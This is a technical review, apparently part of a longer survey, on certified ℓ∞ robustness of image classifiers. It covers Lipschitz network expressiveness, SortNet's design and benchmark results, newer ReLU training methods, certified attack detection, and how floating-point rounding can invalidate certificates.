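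By Corollary 3.11, MaxMin networks cannot approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions of d inputs if depth grows more slowly than d. This is consistent with the universal approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues, which places no limit on depth. Their proof runs two networks side by side and adds a MaxMin layer that takes the maximum or minimum of the two outputs. Approximating a complicated function means repeating this step many times, which makes the network deeper. They also called MaxMin and full sorting equally expressive because a stack of MaxMin layers can carry out a bubble sort, but this too assumes as many layers as needed. Ordinary two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function if they are wide enough, but under the ℓ∞ weight limits, extra width cannot make up for missing MaxMin layers.

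### The Euclidean norm

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not carry over to the Euclidean norm. There, the absolute value is as expressive as MaxMin, as Anil and colleagues had shown. Start by rotating two inputs by 45 degrees:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Then take the absolute value of v and rotate back. The two results are

(u + |v|)/√2 = max(x₁, x₂) and (u − |v|)/√2 = min(x₁, x₂).

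A large enough bias keeps u positive, so the activation doesn't change it. Rotations preserve the length of a vector, so both rotations satisfy a Euclidean weight limit without scaling. Under ℓ∞, each output of a rotation has two weights of size 1/√2, which add up to √2. The two rotations together exceed the limit by a factor of 2, and scaling the weights back down leaves half the maximum. Standard Lipschitz networks lose the same factor on the maximum of two inputs. The argument against the affine layer therefore applies only to ℓ∞, and perhaps to other norms close to it.

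Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in the Euclidean setting if the weights into each first-layer unit have Euclidean length at most 1 and all later layers obey the ℓ∞ limit. In practice, people usually limit the spectral norm of every layer instead, which is the largest factor by which the layer's matrix can lengthen a vector. The proof fails under that limit because it runs two networks side by side, and sending x to the pair (x, x) multiplies its Euclidean length by √2, though it leaves its ℓ∞ size unchanged.

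Anil and colleagues left this question open in 2019, after their experiments turned up no function that such networks failed to approximate. Their cone tests with Euclidean constraints suggest that depth matters there too. In 128 dimensions, MaxMin scored 0.87 out of a possible 1 with three layers and 0.95 with seven. Zhang and colleagues still described the question as open in 2022.

Whether GroupSort networks are universal when every layer has spectral norm 1 appears to be still open. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) proves a universality theorem for layers with spectral norm 1, but only if the last layer may amplify its input by a factor of √2. The guaranteed Lipschitz constant is then √2, so a given margin certifies a radius about 29% smaller. The residual networks of Murari and colleagues are universal without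 this loss, but they use a different kind of layer. *Sandwich Slice* (September 2026) notes that the known universality results for GroupSort rest on mixed constraints, whereas its own experiments use spectral norms. Two months later, *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) approximated functions of Euclidean inputs with GroupSort and still relied on the maximum norm inside the network.

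Classifiers with many classes are also harder to handle in the Euclidean norm. Combining m separate 1-Lipschitz scores guarantees only a Lipschitz constant of at most √m, or about 3.2 for ten classes. Under ℓ∞, a network is 1-Lipschitz whenever each of its scores is, so one can build the scores separately.

### Limits of the other certificates

The ℓ∞ radius of randomized smoothing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has Euclidean length ε√d. Masking the perturbation requires noise of comparable size, and for large d that much noise obscures the image. Zhang and colleagues cite several theoretical papers from 2020 and 2021 which proved that changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. For MNIST, the limit on the radius is about 0.036, up to a constant factor.

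The 1/√d decline for smoothing is milder than the 1/(2d) decline for standard Lipschitz networks. But the smoothing bound comes from the noise and holds for any underlying classifier, while Theorem 3.5 covers one architecture on specially chosen datasets. Zhang and colleagues found it striking that both methods get worse as the norm moves from Euclidean towards ℓ∞, and left the reason as an open question.

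Interval bound propagation also has an impossibility result. In 2021 Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved that there are simple datasets on which interval bounds cannot certify enough robustness for any standard ReLU network. The ReLU network for the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), illustrates how the bounds lose precision. If x lies between −ε and ε, each term lies between 0 and ε, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2ε. The true maximum is ε because the two terms are never both positive, but interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and does not account for this.

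### Bounding the network as a whole

The impossibility theorems for Lipschitz networks assume that the guarantee comes from stacking layers that are each 1-Lipschitz. Zhang and colleagues expect that bounding the Lipschitz constant of the whole network could avoid these limits. For example, bounding the standard network for AND on 1,024 inputs layer by layer certifies a radius of only about 0.0005. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 1/1,024, and a method that could prove this would certify the full radius of 1/2 with the same weights.

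Methods based on semidefinite programming, polynomial optimisation or bound propagation could already bound whole networks in 2022. They take more computation than reading off a margin, and applying one to a finished network is not enough because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a better estimate of the constant does not replace training that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Training for a large certified radius would require recomputing the bound repeatedly as the weights change. Zhang and colleagues left open whether ordinary networks with a carefully designed bound could match the certified robustness of specialised architectures with a reasonable amount of computation.

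## SortNet: design, 2022 results and standing in 2026

For their own architecture, SortNet, Zhang and colleagues kept to stacked 1-Lipschitz layers but built the order statistics, which standard Lipschitz networks cannot compute, into every unit. A SortNet unit adds a bias vector b to its input x, applies a 1-Lipschitz activation σ to each entry, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

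w · sort(σ(x + b)), with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

If no entry of x changes by more than ε, no entry of σ(x + b) does either. Each order statistic is 1-Lipschitz, so the sorted entries also change by at most ε, and so does their weighted sum, because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A standard Lipschitz network has the same limit on its weights but assigns each weight to a fixed input, while SortNet assigns each weight to a rank. A SortNet unit can therefore track the largest entry by putting all its weight on the first rank, whereas a standard unit has to divide its weight among all the inputs that might be largest.

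An ℓ∞-distance unit is the special case where σ is the absolute value, b is the negative of the stored vector, and all the weight is on the largest value.

Biases that keep the groups apart let a full sort reproduce GroupSort without a separate activation. For example, to sort (1, 4, 3, 2, 5, 6) in pairs, the biases subtract 100 from the second pair and 200 from the third. A full sort then gives (4, 1, −97, −98, −194, −195), which is the MaxMin output (4, 1, 3, 2, 6, 5) with the same offsets. The offsets add a constant to the weighted sum, which the next layer's biases can cancel. This works whenever the inputs are bounded.

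SortNet is also more flexible than GroupSort because each unit has its own bias vector. A large negative bias on an input moves it to the last rank, where a weight of zero removes its effect on the unit. In GroupSort, all the units that use a group share one sort, so changing the order for one unit would affect the others.

### Training without sorting

Sorting thousands of entries separately for every unit takes far too much computation. The practical version of SortNet therefore fixes the weights at

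wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1),

where ρ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For ρ = 0.3 the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. With these weights, a random maximum can replace the sort.

Suppose the entries after the bias and activation are (5, 2, 1). Drop each entry with probability 0.3 and take the largest that remains. The result is 5 with probability 0.7. It is 2 if the 5 drops out and the 2 survives, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it is 1 with probability 0.063. If all three drop out, the result is 0. The expected value is

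0.7 × 5 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.063 × 1 = 3.983,

exactly the weighted sum of the sorted entries. In general, the i-th largest entry is the maximum when it survives and the i − 1 larger ones do not, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1). The argument needs non-negative entries, so the activation is the absolute value.

Training therefore resembles dropout, a common technique that switches off random units to reduce overfitting. It also requires less computation, because the network can skip both the dropped inputs and any outputs that the next layer will drop. At ρ = 0.3, this roughly halves the computation in a hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 14.0 seconds, compared with 18.9 seconds for the ℓ∞-distance net.

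The random maximum has the right average for a single unit with fixed inputs, but not for a stack of layers, because the average of a maximum is generally larger than the maximum of the averages. This bias affects only training, since the trained network classifies images by computing the weighted sum directly from the ten largest entries. At ρ = 0.3, the remaining weights total less than 0.00001. Without them, the weights still total at most 1, so the shortened sum is 1-Lipschitz and the certificate remains valid.

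With its weights fixed, the practical version of SortNet still includes the ℓ∞-distance net as the case ρ = 0, but no longer includes GroupSort's freely chosen weighted sums. It learns only biases and has exactly as many parameters as a distance net of the same shape. Zhang and colleagues left learnable weights and a learnable ρ to future work.

In principle, a fixed ρ above 0 reduces expressive power only slightly. If a layer contains ten copies of each unit, the ten largest entries all equal the maximum, and a unit in the next layer returns almost exactly that value. The first layer doesn't need copies because training never drops input pixels, so its units are plain ℓ∞-distance units.

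A maximum still passes its gradient to only one entry, so training uses the same smoothed maximum as the earlier distance nets. The network also subtracts each hidden unit's batch average but, unlike ordinary batch normalisation, does not rescale the units, because rescaling could break the Lipschitz guarantee.

Like the distance net, SortNet has a hybrid version, with two conventional layers on top of five SortNet layers. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no output of the SortNet layers does either, so IBP can start from intervals of ±ε around those outputs. The intervals can then loosen only in the two conventional layers.

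### The 2022 results

Zhang and colleagues tested plain SortNets with 5,120 units per hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tested hybrids on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels (1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images). They trained every model eight times. The table gives the best model for each setting and its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The last column gives the best earlier result from bound propagation or a Lipschitz network.

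| Dataset and ε | Clean | Under PGD | Certified, best run | Certified, median run | Best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% | 98.21% | 98.14% | 98.07% | 97.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% | 94.64% | 93.40% | 93.38% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% | 56.47% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% | 40.08% | 40.06% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 21.57% | 18.18% | 17.64% | 17.64% |
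| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 14.79% | 11.93% | 9.54% | 9.41% | 8.73% |

The paper's main figures are the best of the eight runs, and two of its six records depend on that choice. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the median exceeds the earlier distance net by 0.02 points, or two test images, and only four runs beat that net. On TinyImageNet, the median equals the best IBP result. The gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on ImageNet are solid, since even the worst run beat the earlier record.

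COLT still scored higher than SortNet on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 60.5%. Zhang and colleagues claimed only to be best among methods that can certify in a reasonable time. COLT took about 100,000 seconds (28 hours) to certify its network, while SortNet took 8 seconds for the whole test set.

Zhang and colleagues also report a 22-fold reduction in training time on ImageNet. This figure is for a smaller hybrid, which certified 9.02% and took 715 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 16,269 seconds for CROWN-IBP, the best earlier method. The 9.54% model trained about seven times faster than CROWN-IBP. Both comparisons used a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, on which CROWN-IBP could process only 32 images at a time.

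On CIFAR-10 the short passes partly reflect a trade-off, since SortNet made 3,000 of them. With 1,800 passes, its total training time falls below the distance net's, and it certified 56.05% at 2/255 and 39.81% at 8/255. That is still well above the distance net's result at 2/255 but slightly below it at 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the additional order statistics help by varying ρ from 0 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with the rest of the training unchanged. Values around 0.3 usually did best, often beating ρ = 0, which is the ℓ∞-distance net, by more than 5 points of certified accuracy. They attribute the improvement to the order statistics beyond the maximum.

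However, a positive ρ also brings in dropout, so the experiment changes two things at once. The authors suggest that the randomness may reduce overfitting. They also found that training the earlier distance net for 3,000 passes did not help and sometimes hurt, possibly because of overfitting. Testing a distance net with ordinary dropout in training and a plain maximum at inference would help separate the two explanations. With its own training recipe, the distance net came within a fraction of a point of SortNet at 8/255, so a 5-point gap under SortNet's recipe probably overstates the architecture's advantage.

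That recipe for the distance net did not carry over to datasets with many classes. On TinyImageNet, Zhang and colleagues reached only 11.04% certified accuracy with it, even after searching over its settings, compared with 17.92% for a SortNet hybrid of ordinary size.

The PGD column shows that the margin certificate loses little in practice. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD failed on 41.50% of the images and the certificate covered 40.39%. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 1.11 points to the certified accuracy. Any larger improvement would require a network that classifies more images correctly and with larger margins.

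### ReLU networks overtake SortNet at small radii

Zhang and colleagues thought their results might indicate that designing Lipschitz networks was a better way to achieve certified ℓ∞ robustness than devising bounds for ordinary networks. Since then, ordinary ReLU networks have overtaken SortNet in most settings, mainly because researchers now train them differently.

IBP training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause. The bound is so loose that keeping it small reduces the network's accuracy. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound, the loss under one particular attack, and produces networks that are hard to certify. The newer methods are designed to minimise a value between the two bounds. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) propagated intervals through the first part of a network, then ran an attack within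 the resulting intervals for the second part. The first step overestimates the worst loss and the second underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

The resulting estimate is not a valid bound, but it only guides training. A separate verifier certifies the finished network, usually by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active until it can settle each one. A variant of the 2023 method certified 62.98% of CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, six percentage points more than SortNet.

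Two papers from 2026 add distillation, in which one network (the student) learns partly by imitating another (the teacher). Both use adversarially trained teachers, which resist attacks well but are almost impossible to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, in which the student learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones.

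| Certified accuracy | SortNet (2022) | CC-Dist (February 2026) | AD-CERT (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% | – | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | – | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 64.60% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.52% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 27.88% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 9.54% | 13.96% | – |

The ReLU networks were also more accurate than SortNet on clean images. AD-CERT reached 40.06% on TinyImageNet, compared with SortNet's 25.69%, and CC-Dist reached 28.17% on ImageNet, compared with SortNet's 14.79%.

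The exception is CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where both papers list SortNet as the best method, with a lead of about 4.5 points as of June 2026. De Palma notes that extra generated training images can raise SortNet's score further. ReLU networks have barely improved at 8/255 since 2021, when the best IBP result was 34.97%, less than a point below AD-CERT's. Over the same period, their certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from about 53% to 65%.

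De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius, but nobody has proved a limit that would account for the 4.5 points. The training settings suggest a more specific difficulty. CC-Dist gives the IBP bounds a weight of 0.01 and the attack a weight of 0.99 at 2/255, but gives the two equal weight at 8/255. The larger radius therefore still seems to require heavy use of the loose bounds that the newer methods were meant to avoid and that SortNet does not need.

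SortNet also still certifies far faster than the new leaders at small radii. De Palma estimates that certifying the CC-Dist networks takes about 110,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and two weeks on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is roughly the time COLT needed, although the hardware differs from that of the 2022 experiments. COLT was left out of the 2022 comparison because it took so long to certify.

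### Certified and empirical robustness

The teachers in these papers allow a rough comparison of certified and empirical robustness. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one of the teachers that Melis and colleagues trained had 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. SortNet had 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was thus 24 points below the teacher's, but its certified accuracy was only about 2 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack. Rounding errors aside, SortNet's certified figure holds against every attack within the radius, whereas a stronger attack could still lower the teacher's.

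However, the teacher is a small seven-layer convolutional network, and adversarial training can exceed its 42%. On TinyImageNet, for example, De Palma raised accuracy under attack from 36.07% to 39.98% by using a larger teacher. The gap between SortNet and the strongest empirical defences is therefore larger than 2 points.

The certified accuracy of such teachers is close to zero. De Palma's verifier certified none of the first 500 test images for the teacher at 8/255. This does not prove that the teacher is fragile on those images, because the verifier was limited to 600 seconds per image and may have run out of time.

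### Detecting attacks

A Lipschitz network can also help detect attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by Rui Zhang rather than Bohang Zhang, uses the fact that an attack with a limited budget cannot get far past the decision boundary. In a 1-Lipschitz network under ℓ∞, a perturbation of size ε can change the difference between two scores by at most 2ε. Part of this change must cancel the original margin before the prediction can change, and only the rest can become margin for the wrong class. A successful attack therefore always ends with a margin of at most 2ε.

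A detector that rejects every input with a margin of 2ε or less will therefore catch every successful attack of size up to ε, but it will also reject every clean image whose certified radius is no larger than ε. The guarantee leads to more rejections rather than more wrong answers, which suits a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person.

Their paper is about Euclidean perturbations. SortNet's guarantee covers these too, because a perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes no coordinate by more than ε. On a CIFAR-10 SortNet, they report certified detection of 100% of attacks, with fewer false alarms than the other certified detectors they compared. False alarms can be very common on ordinary networks, where they estimate the Lipschitz constant locally. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Adversarially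 training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

### Rounding errors

All of these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for certificates that rounding makes false. The experiments used ReLU networks running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, with Euclidean certificates from a formally verified program that makes no rounding errors itself.

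On normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search around the certified test images found none. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the check by a wide margin.

An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certifier didn't detect the change. But in floating-point arithmetic, adding and subtracting such large numbers loses the small digits that determine the predicted class. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were false. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced 370 false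 certificates, or 7.9%. These counts are minimums because the search for false certificates was incomplete.

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the certified radius. A larger constant would not fix the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The stricter check rejects all the false certificates that the search found. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements of the network at higher precision recover most of the loss.

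Murray did not test SortNet, but its certificate depends on the same assumption. SortNet's units perform fewer roundings than ordinary ones, since sorting and taking absolute values are exact and the weighted sum has only ten terms. But its biases are unconstrained, so someone supplying a SortNet could hide large ones that cancel in a later layer. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below one million are 1/16 apart, which is almost exactly the margin a certificate at 8/255 requires when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.
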